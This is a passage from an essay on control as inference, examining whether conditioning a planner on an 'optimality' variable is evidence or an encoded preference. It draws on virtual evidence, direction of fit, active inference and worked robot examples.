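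Bayes' rule gives the same numbers whether the agent has learned O = 1 or only supposed it, so we can't tell from the calculation which it has done. The difference is that the agent later drops what it has supposed but keeps what it has learned. An agent can also suppose things it couldn't sensibly believe. Nobody could sensibly believe "it's raining but I don't believe it is", but one can suppose that it's raining and that one doesn't believe it. *a friendly amendment to the standard analysis of supposition* uses sentences of this kind to raise a problem for the view that supposing a claim means judging as one would if one believed it. Similarly, a planner can suppose that the arm has succeeded while its records show that the arm hasn't moved.

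### Virtual evidence

Bayesian modellers use a device that looks almost exactly like O to represent real evidence. Suppose the door sensor breaks and a caretaker reports the door's state by radio, but static drowns out most of the message. The engineer thinks she heard "open". Her model has no variable for a noise that sounded like "open", and nobody has measured how often such noises occur when the door is open.

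In 1988 Judea Pearl proposed a method called virtual evidence for entering such a report. The engineer adds a binary node with an arrow from the door, chooses the probability that the node is 1 for each state of the door, and sets the node to 1. If she judges the noise to be four times as likely when the door is open as when it is closed, she can use 0.8 for open and 0.2 for closed.

*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) shows that only the ratio of the node's two probabilities matters, and that the node has no effect if they are equal. The paper also states Pearl's rule without adding a node. Virtual evidence, like the door sensor's report, is therefore still evidence even though its node can be deleted.

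Richard Jeffrey, whose example was an observation by candlelight, offers another way to handle an unclear report. Under his rule, the engineer decides how confident she now is that the door is open, then adjusts her other beliefs to match. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) warns that confusing the two methods can lead to very different results. Suppose the door is open only one day in five. If 0.8 is the confidence she settles on under Jeffrey's rule, her credence that the door is open becomes 0.8, whatever it was before. If 0.8 and 0.2 are instead Pearl's likelihoods for open and closed, multiplying each by its prior gives 0.16 in both cases, so her credence becomes 0.5. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, analyse both methods in one framework and ask how to interpret informal statements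 of evidence.

The optimality variable follows Pearl's method. Its likelihoods combine with the action prior, so a prior of 0.1 on the better action gives a posterior of only 0.232. Under Jeffrey's rule, the designer would instead state the new probability of each action, which amounts to writing the policy by hand.

Vagueness need not stop "this step was optimal" from being evidence, since virtual evidence is vague too. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013) describes methods from the 1980s that represent new knowledge by a "virtual proposition", which is assumed to be true but never specified. The engineer can't say exactly what she heard either, but she did hear something, and she would probably have heard something else if the door had been shut.

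No such event produces O = 1, which affects the value of the update. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* shows that an agent never expects to lose by updating on free virtual evidence if the pieces of evidence it considers possible form a partition, meaning that exactly one will arrive. The agent calculates this expectation from its prior credences about which piece will arrive. With the original sensor, the robot expects the report "open" with probability 0.6, which would raise its credence in an open door to 0.75, and "shut" with probability 0.4, which would lower it to 0.125. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, which equals its present credence.

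In the two-action example, O = 1 has probability 0.684 and would raise the probability of the better action from 0.5 to 0.731, while O = 0 has probability 0.316 and would lower it to 0. Weighted by these probabilities, the two results average 0.5, the starting value. But the planner always enters O = 1, so it can predict the rise to 0.731. If O = 1 were information, a planner that could predict it would already have taken it into account.

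### The hand already on the cup

Nobody observes O, but this is less of a problem if the observation is openly hypothetical. Todorov, in *Parallels between sensory and motor information processing*, asks the reader to imagine a person who wants to grasp a coffee cup within one second. To turn this into inference, he shifts the time axis by a second, so that the grasp is already complete, and adds a "fictive sensory measurement" of the hand around the cup. The problem is now to infer which muscle activations, starting from the world as it was a second ago, caused the hand to end up there. Only the first activation is needed. Once the body has produced it, the same calculation starts again from 0.99 seconds ago.

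He admits that the inference is odd. Many movements end with a hand around a cup, and no measurements arrive for a whole second, whereas in ordinary perception they arrive all the time.

A smaller example shows the correspondence exactly. A joint has to produce a target torque t\* without moving. Several muscles pull on it with activations u, and the resulting torque is Mu, where M contains the muscles' moment arms. The controller minimises

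$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|t^* - Mu\|^2 + \tfrac{r}{2}\,\|u\|^2.$$

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises effort. (Here r is the weight on effort, not a reward.) Take two muscles with moment arms of 1, a target torque of 1 and an effort weight of 1. The cost becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - u_1 - u_2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1^2 + u_2^2).$$

At the minimum, a small change in either activation makes no difference to the cost, so u₁ = 1 − u₁ − u₂ and u₂ = 1 − u₁ − u₂. The two activations are therefore equal, and each is 1/3, which gives a cost of 1/6. Setting both to 1/2 would hit the target exactly, but the effort alone would bring the cost to 1/4.

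In the inference version, each activation has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/r, which is 1 here. A fictitious sensor measures the torque with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and it reads 1:

$$y = u_1 + u_2 + \varepsilon = 1.$$

By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of the activations is proportional to the exponential of minus the cost above. The most probable activations are therefore the ones that minimize this cost, again 1/3 each. More directly, the three unknown quantities (two activations and the noise) have to add up to 1. All three have mean 0 and variance 1 beforehand, so the most probable explanation gives each of them a third.

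The two muscles together then produce a torque of 2/3. If a real torque sensor had read 1, we could reasonably conclude that the true torque was 2/3 and that the sensor had read 1/3 too high, because real sensors make errors. The fictitious sensor makes no errors, and the missing 1/3 is torque the controller gives up to save effort. Lowering the effort weight to 0.1 raises each activation to 0.476 and the torque to 0.952. In the inference version, the same change raises the prior variance of each activation from 1 to 10, as if someone had found out that the muscles often pull harder, when only the penalty on effort has changed.

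The correspondence is exact, but the conclusion is conditional. If the sensor had read 1, the activations would most probably have been 1/3 each. The sensor has not read 1, and the muscles are still at rest. To derive a command from this conclusion, the controller needs another premise, roughly "do now what you would most probably have done if you had succeeded".

Acting on this premise can lead to bad choices. Suppose a robot grips cups by the rim nine times out of ten and by the handle otherwise. The rim grip holds half the time and the handle grip always holds. If a cup is now securely in the gripper, the probability that the robot took it by the rim is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1), or about 82 per cent. That correctly infers what the robot did, but a robot about to pick up a cup should still use the handle, because that grip is more reliable.

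With equal priors, the posterior favors the handle two to one, so the premise is safe for a single choice if the robot takes the most probable action. But equal priors misdescribe this robot, which hardly ever uses the handle. Here the posterior favors the better action only when the prior leaves out the robot's habits, and then it no longer describes what the robot probably did.

### Success as an event with a probability

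A defender of the evidence view can avoid fictions by identifying O = 1 with an event that might really happen. The decision analysts' binary node looks promising, since its probability of being true is an outcome's value rescaled to between 0 and 1. If that number is the chance of success, then O = 1 means that the attempt succeeded, and actions affect the probability of success just as a door's state affects the probability of a sensor report.

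Cooper's method computes, for each decision, how probable success would be if that decision were made. It does not condition on success. He used the word "evidence" for variables whose values are already known, such as a medical finding, and never included the success node among them. Shachter and Peot instead conditioned on success and computed how probable each decision was. With a uniform prior, the two methods choose the same action. In the gripper example, with the robot's real habits as the prior, Cooper's method still picks the handle, while conditioning on success picks the rim.

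Cooper's direction is also the usual one in decision theory, where an agent supposes an action and asks what would follow. Eva and colleagues explain that evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether this supposition should be indicative or subjunctive. James Joyce defends the causal side in a 1999 book. On either account, the agent supposes the action and tries to work out the chances of success.

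Even with a uniform prior, conditioning on success can favour the wrong choice when there is more than one decision. Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors. The left one leads to two doors, of which one always opens and the other never does. The right one leads to two doors that each open 60 per cent of the time. If the robot's later choice of door has a uniform prior, success has probability 0.5 on the left and 0.6 on the right, so conditioning on success favours the right corridor. But a robot that knows the doors can be sure of getting through on the left. Shachter and Peot avoid this mistake by settling the last decision first. They condition on success to find the best final choice, replace the uniform prior with that choice, and then condition on success again to settle the decision before it. The steps beyond the first conditioning come from the aim of choosing well.

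Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, apply the idea to tasks with no fixed length. They use a binary reward, whose probability of being 1 is the expected reward after rescaling, and treat "reward = 1" as an observation. To make later rewards count for less, they draw the task's length T at random with probability (1 − γ)γ^T, where γ is the discount factor, and give the reward only at the last step. The likelihood of a reward of 1 is then (1 − γ) times the expected discounted return. For example, if γ is 0.9 and a reward of 1 is certain at step 3 and impossible at other steps, the discounted return is 0.9³, or 0.729, and the likelihood is 0.1 × 0.729, or 0.0729.

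They then search for the policy that makes this observation most probable. In the standard version of their algorithm, each round computes the posterior over actions given a reward of 1 and makes that posterior the new policy. If the two actions in the running example lead to a reward with probabilities 1 and 0.368, the policy's probability of choosing the better action rises from 0.5 to 0.731, then 0.881, then 0.953, and approaches 1. Their experiments use a faster update that goes straight to the best action. Each round of the standard version conditions on the same observation again, which is valid because the policy is a setting to be adjusted and has no true value to estimate. A scientist estimating a true value would be wrong to count one reading three times.

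In one test, a planner had to reach a goal in a maze of 100 by 100 cells, where 20 per cent of moves went astray and the walls were traps. A reward of 1 meant arriving at the goal, so its probability was a real chance that one could estimate by running the maze many times. The planner's policies matched those from standard dynamic programming in every cell that the agent was at all likely to visit.

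When there is no goal to reach, the rescaled number is harder to interpret as a real chance of success, because adding an outcome that almost never happens can halve it. In Cooper's worked example, the values run from −3 to 7, so he divides by 10, and the better action makes the node true with probability 0.51. If he had added an outcome worth 17 that almost never happens, he would have divided by 20, and that probability would have dropped to about 0.255, although the action's expected value would still be about 2.1.

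The utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Shachter and Peot cite for their rescaling, supplies an event that "Utility = 1" could refer to. An outcome has utility 0.7 if a person is indifferent between getting it for certain and entering a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability 0.7 and the worst otherwise. "Utility = 1" would then mean winning that lottery. But nobody holds the lottery, so this observation is hypothetical too. Shachter and Peot also give a version without rescaling, in which the node's numbers can be any real numbers and needn't add up to 1. They call these numbers a valuation to distinguish them from probabilities, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

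In *The Neural Costs of Optimal Control*, Gershman and Wilson study how a brain with limited resources might approximate expected utility. They derive a lower bound on its logarithm without introducing an event that stands for success. They point out that the bound resembles the one that approximate Bayesian inference uses for the probability of the evidence, with utility in place of the likelihood. So a utility can fill the likelihood's place in the mathematics without being the probability of any event.

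### An uncertain target

Economists have a better candidate for the missing event. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (1996), and later Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), interpreted utility as the probability of meeting a target that the decision-maker doesn't know exactly. Suppose a robot fetches screws before it knows the size of the order. The order will be for 2 screws with probability 0.5, 4 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.2. Bringing 2 is enough with probability 0.5, bringing 4 with probability 0.8, and bringing 10 with certainty.

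These probabilities behave like a utility function. A tray that always holds 4 screws fills the order with probability 0.8. A tray that is equally likely to hold 2 or 10 screws does so with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.75, although it holds 6 screws on average. The robot should take the first tray, as a cautious decision-maker would, and the caution comes entirely from uncertainty about the size of the order. This works only if the size of the order does not depend on how many screws the tray holds.

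Levine's exponential likelihood can be read in the same way. The loss of an action is minus its reward, and an imagined inspector accepts any loss below some tolerance. If the tolerance is drawn for each case from an exponential distribution with mean α, the inspector accepts a given loss with probability exp(−loss/α), which is the likelihood of O = 1. At α = 1, a loss of 1 passes 36.8 per cent of the time. For a whole trajectory, the inspector compares the total loss with a single tolerance, which gives the same probability as multiplying the likelihoods of all the steps.

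A real inspector would remove most of the difficulties with the likelihood. The temperature would be the inspector's average tolerance, which an engineer could estimate by counting rejections. Restating losses in cents instead of euros would also multiply the tolerance by 100, so the policy would stay the same. And p(O = 1) would have a definite value, because the inspector's decisions would show how large the losses are.

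Most control problems have no inspector, and designers choose α to get the behaviour they want. One can always construct a random target that reproduces a bounded, increasing utility function, but that doesn't show that anyone has set one.

A real inspector would not justify the policy either. In the two-action example, the better action has no loss and always passes, so an agent that wants to pass should take it every time. The policy obtained by conditioning on acceptance takes it only 73.1 per cent of the time and passes 83.0 per cent of the time. The 73.1 per cent is the better action's share of accepted cases when someone chooses at random, which is not a good way to get accepted.

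### Inferring what someone else wants

The likelihood of actions has to be realistic when an observer uses it to work out another person's goals. Toussaint and Storkey mention earlier research that used probabilistic inference to recognise what an agent was doing, without computing what it ought to do. Brian Ziebart's work began with the same kind of problem, in which the observer sees a person's actions, doesn't know the rewards, and assumes that the person acts nearly optimally.

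Suppose a colleague can have tea or coffee each morning. An observer thinks it equally likely that tea's reward for her is 1 higher than coffee's or 1 lower. If she follows the posterior policy at α = 1, she takes her preferred drink 73.1 per cent of the time. After seeing her take tea once, the observer assigns a probability of 0.731 to her preferring tea. If she takes tea on three mornings out of four, that probability rises to 0.881.

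Without the assumption of near-optimality, the model would give each drink the action prior's probability of 50 per cent, and watching her choose would reveal nothing about what she likes. So O = 1 matters here, and the observer could have good grounds for it. For instance, the observer could offer her choices where one option is obviously better, such as one euro or two, and count how often she takes it. These counts test the probability of each action given the rewards, which is the likelihood used to infer her preferences.

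A difference in reward of 1 at α = 1 and a difference of 2 at α = 2 lead to the same behaviour, so the observer can't tell from her choice of drinks alone whether she has a mild preference that she follows fairly reliably or a strong one that she follows carelessly.

Inferring a person's rewards from her choices of tea and coffee is the best case for treating the model as a theory about evidence, but the evidence is her choices. We assume in the background that she acts nearly optimally, which makes those choices informative about her rewards. A planner, by contrast, already has the rewards, and it has no actions to observe because it hasn't acted yet.

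The planner could still use the model by asking what a near-optimal expert with the same rewards would do, and then copying the expert. That again requires a step from a prediction to a decision. A prediction that an expert will take the worse action 26.9 per cent of the time may be exactly right, since experts make mistakes, but a robot that adopts it as its policy will take the worse action just as often, even though it knows which action is better.

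## The case that it encodes a preference

A prediction of what an expert would do gives a robot a reason to do the same only if the robot aims to get what the expert gets. Philosophers of action call this aim a desire. On the preference view, conditioning on O = 1 supplies the desire, so "this step was optimal" states an aim even though it is worded as a report.

### Direction of fit

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose both lists include butter, but the man bought margarine. The detective should correct his list, while the shopper should keep his list as it is and go back for the butter.

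Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief should match the world, as the detective's list should match the basket, whereas the world should match a desire, as the basket should match the shopper's list. Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) draws the distinction by what a mental state does. A person's belief that there is butter in her basket tends to go away when she looks and sees none, while her desire for butter in the basket tends to stay and disposes her to put some there.

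The Humean theory, named after David Hume, adds that beliefs and desires are distinct and that action requires both. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give the example of someone who turns on the light to get to the fridge because she wants to eat and believes the fridge is in the kitchen. Someone who had the same belief but wasn't hungry might stay in bed.

The distinction between beliefs and desires doesn't require conscious thought. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) applies it to patterns of activity in sensory systems and to loss functions in reward systems. We can therefore also apply it to the numbers in a robot's program.

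### What failure revises

Suppose a robot with a low battery stands at a junction. Its map shows a charger at the end of the left corridor and an empty room at the end of the right one. Reaching the charger has reward 0 and reaching the empty room has reward −1, so conditioning on O = 1 sends the robot left with probability 0.731. It goes left and finds the empty room, so it corrects the map and returns to the junction. Conditioning on O = 1 again now sends it right with probability 0.731.

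The failure changed the map and, through it, the policy. But the program again set O to 1 before the second attempt, and the likelihood of 0.368 for the empty room stayed the same. That number comes from the reward and doesn't depend on how often the robot ends up in empty rooms. By contrast, if the door sensor keeps reporting "open" while the robot keeps bumping into shut doors, the engineer should raise the figure of 0.3 for false reports.

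By Smith's test, the map behaves like a belief, because it changed when the robot saw the empty room. The value O = 1 and its likelihoods behave like a desire, because they stayed the same after that observation and led the robot to try the other corridor.

Recent work on related methods describes the same arrangement. According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, standard active inference represents rewards as a fixed prior over desired outcomes, which inference conditions on but does not update. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) notes that a distribution over plans obtained in this way depends only on priors, so it would be better called an "updated prior" than a "posterior".

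Resistance to revision isn't enough to make something a desire, though. A planner may also store the strength of gravity as 9.81 and never revise it. But the planner does nothing to make gravity equal 9.81, and if someone took the robot to the Moon, the number would be wrong and an engineer ought to correct it. If every room in the building turned out to be empty, the reward of −1 for an empty room would not be a mistake, because the robot would just be unable to get what it was looking for.

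The likelihoods of O = 1 determine which outcomes the robot favours. If the charger and the empty room had equal rewards, conditioning on O = 1 would leave the action prior unchanged. Conditioning applies the likelihoods to the choice of action, much as a shopper uses a list to decide what to buy, whereas a detective would use the list to record what the shopper bought.

If the robot's policy expresses a preference, it must be a preference for reward that the robot weighs against something else. A robot that only wanted O to be 1 would always take the better action, because that would make O = 1 certain, but this policy reaches O = 1 with probability 0.830.

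### Why the likelihood is exponential

Because rewards add and likelihoods multiply, the exponential makes a trajectory's likelihood depend only on its total reward. No other increasing function meets this demand, which for a likelihood function f is

$$f(x + y) = f(x)\, f(y).$$

Setting x and y to 0 gives f(0) = f(0)², so f(0) is 1 unless f is zero everywhere. Two steps with reward −1 give f(−2) = f(−1)², and two steps with reward −0.5 give f(−0.5) = √f(−1). In the same way, f(−1) determines f at every fraction. Since f must also increase with reward, its values at the fractions determine its values everywhere else. The only solutions are f(r) = exp(r/α), where the temperature α is the one free number.

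A linear likelihood such as 1 + r/2, for rewards between −2 and 0, does not meet this demand. Two losses of 0.5 give 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.5625, while a step with no loss and then a loss of 1 give 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. The planner would prefer to spread its losses, although the totals are equal. Under the exponential at α = 1, both trajectories get 0.368. An engineer who cares how losses are spread should put that into the reward.

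Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, argue in the other direction. They start with the probabilities that describe a system's behaviour and ask what utility function could correspond to them. They require three things of such a function:

- The utility of any event A, given any event B, is a real number.
- Utilities add up, apart from a constant β: U(A and B | C) = U(A | C) + U(B | A and C) − β.
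- A more probable event has a higher utility than a less probable one.

In their example of the second axiom, the utility of coffee and a croissant equals the utility of coffee, plus the utility of a croissant for someone who already has coffee, minus the constant. The constant is there because only differences in utility have meaning.

If the utility of an event is a function of its probability, these axioms force it to be

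$$U = \alpha \log P + \beta, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The proof takes n events that each have probability p given the ones before, so their joint probability is pⁿ. If g is the utility minus β, additivity gives g(pⁿ) = n g(p), so an event with probability 0.25 has twice the g of one with probability 0.5. For probabilities that aren't powers of each other, the third axiom bounds the ratio of their g values. For example, 0.3¹⁰ lies between 0.5¹⁸ and 0.5¹⁷, so g(0.3) is between 1.7 and 1.8 times g(0.5). Higher powers narrow this range to the ratio of the logarithms, about 1.737.

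Solving for P gives probability as an exponential function of utility. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) restates the axioms in terms of gains in utility and also considers negative α, which describes an opponent. In the two-action example, α = −1 gives the worse action a probability of 0.731.

The theorem depends heavily on the third axiom. Ortega and Braun give this axiom what they call a teleological interpretation, in which one event is more probable than another because it is more desirable. That is a reasonable description of what an agent does on purpose, but not of what happens to it. A robot may assign rain a higher probability than sunshine without wanting rain. Ortega and Braun make a related distinction between "propensities", the probabilities with which a system produces its outputs, and "plausibilities", the probabilities with which it expects its inputs.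 The theorem shows how to convert probabilities to utilities if the probabilities express preferences, but it can't show that they express preferences. It would also give a utility function to a biased coin that lands heads 73.1 per cent of the time, with heads worth 1 more than tails at α = 1.

Ortega and Braun then suppose that a system already has some behaviour P₀ and that someone adds a utility function U. The new behaviour maximises expected U minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P₀. With P₀ as the action prior and U as the reward, this optimisation gives the same policy as conditioning on O = 1. Ortega and Braun interpret the divergence as a measure of the resources that a limited decision-maker uses to change the system's behaviour. On this interpretation, the robot takes the worse action 26.9 per cent of the time because, at α = 1, moving the policy closer to always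 taking the better action would increase the divergence penalty by more than it increased expected reward. Real robots may not face this limit, since a program that has calculated both rewards can pick the larger one with almost no further computation.

### Habit or desire

The same mathematics leads to the hardest objection to the preference view. As Levine notes, one can absorb any action prior into the reward:

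$$p(a)\, \exp(r(a)/\alpha) = \exp\big([r(a) + \alpha \log p(a)]/\alpha\big).$$

Conversely, a prior of 0.731 and 0.269 with equal rewards produces the same policy as an even prior with rewards of 0 and −1. But a prior doesn't seem to be the kind of thing that could be a desire. It might record how often the robot has taken each action, or how often someone expects it to. If a habit and a desire can replace each other without changing the robot's behaviour, that behaviour gives us no reason to say that the reward encodes a preference.

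The reply is that the two differ as soon as something else changes. The table compares three robots that choose between actions A and B, and all take A with probability 0.731 at α = 1. In the third robot, a stronger reward for A counteracts a habit of choosing B.

| Robot | Prior on A | Rewards of A and B | Probability of A | After changing the rewards to −1 and 0 | After lowering α to 0.5 instead |
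|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No habit | 0.5 | 0, −1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.881 |
| Habit only | 0.731 | 0, 0 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| Desire against habit | 0.269 | 0, −2 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.953 |

When the task changes and an engineer rewrites only the rewards, the robot without a habit switches its preference completely, while the robot with a habit of choosing A becomes undecided. Psychologists run a similar test on rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. A rat that presses out of habit keeps pressing the lever afterward.

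Lowering the temperature α also distinguishes the reward from the prior, because it magnifies differences in reward and leaves the prior unchanged. Levine's exchange of prior for reward still holds at each temperature, but the term added to the reward, α log p, changes with α.

A change in the world also shows the difference between rewards and a prior. In the earlier fork example, the robot went right with probability 0.731 because the room on the left had the worse rewards. A second robot with no rewards could behave the same way if someone wrote 0.731 for "right" into its prior. Suppose a builder swaps the two rooms and both robots learn of it. For the first robot, the totals become 0 for left and −3 for right, and it goes left with probability 0.953. The second still goes right with probability 0.731. The first robot has an aim that it can combine with new beliefs about the building,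 as the Humean theory requires of a desire, whereas the second has stored only the result of someone's earlier planning.

This reply depends on knowing which numbers a robot's designers or its own learning process will change, and why. A number functions as a reward if it changes with the goal, and as a prior if it changes with the record of past behaviour, whatever its name in the code. A prior that someone rewrote every time the task changed would therefore function as a reward.

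In some agents, the prior also reflects past rewards. Suppose a robot uses each round's policy as its prior for the next, with rewards of 0 for A and −1 for B. After three rounds, the probability of A has risen from 0.5 to 0.953. If an engineer then swaps the rewards, the probability falls to 0.881, 0.731 and then 0.5 over the next three rounds, and the robot favours B only in the fourth. During those three rounds, an observer would have trouble telling what the robot prefers, because the prior still carries the effect of a reward that is no longer in the program.

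### Preferences as expected observations

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, puts value in a prior on purpose. An agent that prefers a full battery gives a high prior probability to observing one, then chooses actions that make such observations likely. In a version for states that the agent can see directly, *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) scores each plan a by its expected free energy. With Q for the states that the agent predicts and C for the distribution of states that it prefers,

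$$G(a) = E_{Q(s \mid a)}[-\log C(s)] - \mathcal{H}[Q(s \mid a)] = D_{KL}(Q(s \mid a) \,\|\, C(s)).$$

Plans with lower scores are better, and the best plan makes the predicted states match the preferred ones. Suppose C assigns probability 0.731 to reaching the charger and 0.269 to reaching the empty room, which are the exponentials of 0 and −1 rescaled to add up to 1. When each corridor leads to a known room, the entropy is zero and the scores are 0.313 for the charger and 1.313 for the empty room. If the robot chooses each plan with probability proportional to exp(−G), it goes to the charger with probability 0.731, the same probability as when it conditions on O = 1.

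The two methods give different results if there is a third corridor, which leads to the charger 73.1 per cent of the time and otherwise to the empty room. Its predictions match C exactly, so its score is 0, the best possible. The robot now takes the third corridor with probability 0.5 and the one that always leads to the charger with probability 0.366. It favours the gamble even though it supposedly prefers the charger to the empty room. The frequency of rain should match a weather forecast, but a robot with a low battery has no reason to want an empty room 26.9 per cent of the time. The effect disappears if C is concentrated on the charger. With rewards of 0 and −1 and α = 0.1, the third corridor's score is about 2.1 and that of the certain one is close to 0.

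Millidge and colleagues formally compare control as inference with active inference. Control as inference adds O to the model and encodes value in O's likelihood, while active inference adds no variable and biases the prior over observations towards rewarding ones. When the agent can't see the state directly, both objectives include a term for expected reward, and both can include a term for staying close to the action prior. The remaining terms differ, so that control as inference favours states that produce clear observations, while active inference favours observations from which the agent learns about the state, which gives it a reason to explore.

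Millidge and colleagues also construct a hybrid that biases the likelihood of observations instead of the prior. If the agent sees the state and the biased likelihood equals the likelihood of O = 1, the hybrid has exactly the same objective as control as inference. The biased observation then has to represent what the agent wants, so it can no longer represent what the agent's sensors would detect. Control as inference uses a separate variable for each of these. Millidge and colleagues describe active inference as "contaminating the veridical generative model with value-imbuing biases", where the generative model is the agent's model of how the world produces its observations.

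This could do harm when a robot relies on a battery gauge. Suppose the battery is full half the time, and the gauge reads "empty" with probability 0.8 when the battery is empty and 0.2 when it is full. After an "empty" reading, the robot should assign a probability of 0.2 to the battery being full. If its designers have raised the prior for a full battery to 0.9 because they want it full, the same reading leaves that probability at 0.692. The robot may then skip the charger because the preference built into its prior makes a full battery seem likely.

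Adding O to the model doesn't by itself prevent this. If a full battery has reward 0 and an empty one has reward −1, conditioning on both the reading and O = 1 gives a full battery a probability of 0.405, which is still too high. This happens because the posterior combines goals and facts, even though the model represents them separately. Millidge and colleagues avoid this by requiring the distribution over states to follow the agent's model of the dynamics, so that only the actions respond to O.

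*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) also criticizes how active inference combines desires with the model. Perception conditions on past observations, and a planner that copied this method would condition on the future outcomes it desires. One solution is to add an auxiliary variable that, like O, depends on how desirable an outcome is. Active inference instead merges the desired distribution and the generative model into a single reference function, and the paper traces several difficulties in the theory to this step.

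The two devices can be used together. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) adds a binary optimality variable to an active inference model to "bend" the agent's expectations towards certain outcomes. It describes the agent as having an inherent belief that it will observe the variable. By Smith's test, that belief would be a desire, since no observation could remove it.

### Can one prediction be both?

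Some supporters of active inference accept this mixture of desire and prediction. *Born to act* argues that a brain has no direct access to the outside world, so it can desire only its own goal states, which it predicts. On this account, desire is a form of prediction. As Yon and colleagues describe the position, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects this because it expects not to be hungry.

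Yon and colleagues object that a single prediction can't represent both how things are and how a person wants them to be. Suppose a person's hand is by her side and she wants it around a mug. If her brain represents both facts by a single prediction about her hand, that prediction must be wrong about one of them. Proponents of such theories answer that the brain gives the prediction "my hand is on the mug" a very high weight, so that the muscles move to make it true. But the weights are relative, so giving the prediction more weight gives sensory evidence less, and the brain should largely stop perceiving the hand while it moves. People do perceive it, since they correct a reach halfway through when something disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same problem for speech, since speakers also monitor and correct their movements while speaking.

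Yon and colleagues add cases in which desire and expectation conflict. People with an addiction can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel a strong urge to do something they believe will have no effect.

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, describe a reply in which the brain gives some predictions, which they call "first priors", priority over others. If priority means that sensory evidence can't easily overturn them, first priors work as desires by Smith's test, whatever we call them. This explains how a prediction can move someone to act, but the brain still needs a separate, revisable prediction to keep track of the hand.

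Wilson and colleagues defend active inference by pointing out that its usual models already contain both belief and desire, with the agent's posterior over hidden states serving as belief and its prior preferences over observations serving as desire. The agent can therefore represent where it is while preferring to observe something else, and the gap between the two drives its choice of action. The formula for G has this structure, since Q and C are different distributions. In the battery example, a robot built this way would keep 0.5 as its prior for a full battery when it reads the gauge, and use 0.9 only when it compares plans.

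This defence works for models that keep two distributions, but it doesn't show that desires are nothing but predictions. These models work only because one of the two distributions is exempt from revision. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) makes the exemption explicit. It inserts the desired distribution into the world model through an intervention, which sets a variable instead of observing it, and gives that distribution the role of the reward function.

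In *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025) express both frameworks using one model, which multiplies the usual factors for dynamics and observations by "goal priors" on future states and observations. These priors may be proportional to a reward. All the methods they compare minimise the same quantity on this model, with different corrections for entropy. Active inference differs from the closest form of planning by one term, which penalises states whose observations are ambiguous.

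The goal priors are separate factors in this model, so they don't change the dynamics or the sensor model. A goal prior proportional to exp(r) is also the same factor that remains after deleting O, which weakens the contrast between putting value in a prior and putting it in a likelihood. Either way, the agent's model contains a factor that somebody chose to serve a goal, and the harm comes from using that factor to interpret sensors.

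*What Information Buys in Active Inference* measures regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the environment and acts optimally. It finds that when both frameworks choose actions with probability proportional to exponentiated scores, their regret on some tasks keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes. The two-action example shows one way this can happen. An agent that takes the worse action 26.9 per cent of the time loses about 269 units of reward over 1,000 runs, and more experience can't help because it already knows both rewards. Moving the preference from a likelihood to a prior wouldn't reduce that loss.

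### Rewards that an agent learns

So far, nothing that happened to the robot could change the reward, but many agents have to learn the reward. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, the agents that group similar states together estimate each action's reward by averaging the rewards they have received for it. For actions they haven't tried, they start from an estimate of 1, the highest possible value. If a robot starts with that estimate and then receives 0.2 every time it takes the action, its estimate falls to 0.2, so the estimate is a belief by Smith's test.

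A reward model trained on people's judgments is a clearer mixed case. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to tidy a kitchen but can't write down what counts as tidy. She shows people pairs of results and asks which they prefer. A common model sets the probability that a person prefers result A to result B at 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. If 731 people out of 1,000 prefer A, the estimate of d is 1. With an even prior over A and B and α = 1, the robot then produces A with probability 0.731.

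Here the likelihood of O responds to evidence. If a larger survey splits evenly, the estimated difference falls to 0 and the robot becomes indifferent between the results. The engineer can check the estimate by asking more people, which partly answers the objection that nobody can test the likelihoods of O. But no number of further votes would determine the right temperature α, which controls how strongly the robot acts on the estimate. With the same 731 votes and α = 0.1, the robot produces A with probability 0.99995.

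The two directions of fit show up in how the robot should respond to failure. If it puts all the cups in the oven and people dislike the result, its estimate of the reward was wrong and should change. If it drops a cup on the way to the cupboard, its model of its own grip was wrong, and the reward estimate should stay the same. In both cases, the program conditions on O = 1 on the next attempt. The learned reward is a belief about what people like, and conditioning on O = 1 makes the robot act on that belief.

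But experience can change a goal without correcting it. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* also mentions agents that set their own goals from their data, such as one that regulates its internal state and adapts its targets. A person who stops wanting food after a meal hasn't discovered that her hunger was mistaken. If the agent lowers its target temperature after a week in a cold building, the data caused the change but didn't show that the old target was false. The kitchen robot's estimate is different because it can be wrong about people's judgments. Their feedback can correct the robot about what they like, but not the engineer's decision to make their liking the reward.

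## What conditioning on optimality does when outcomes depend on luck

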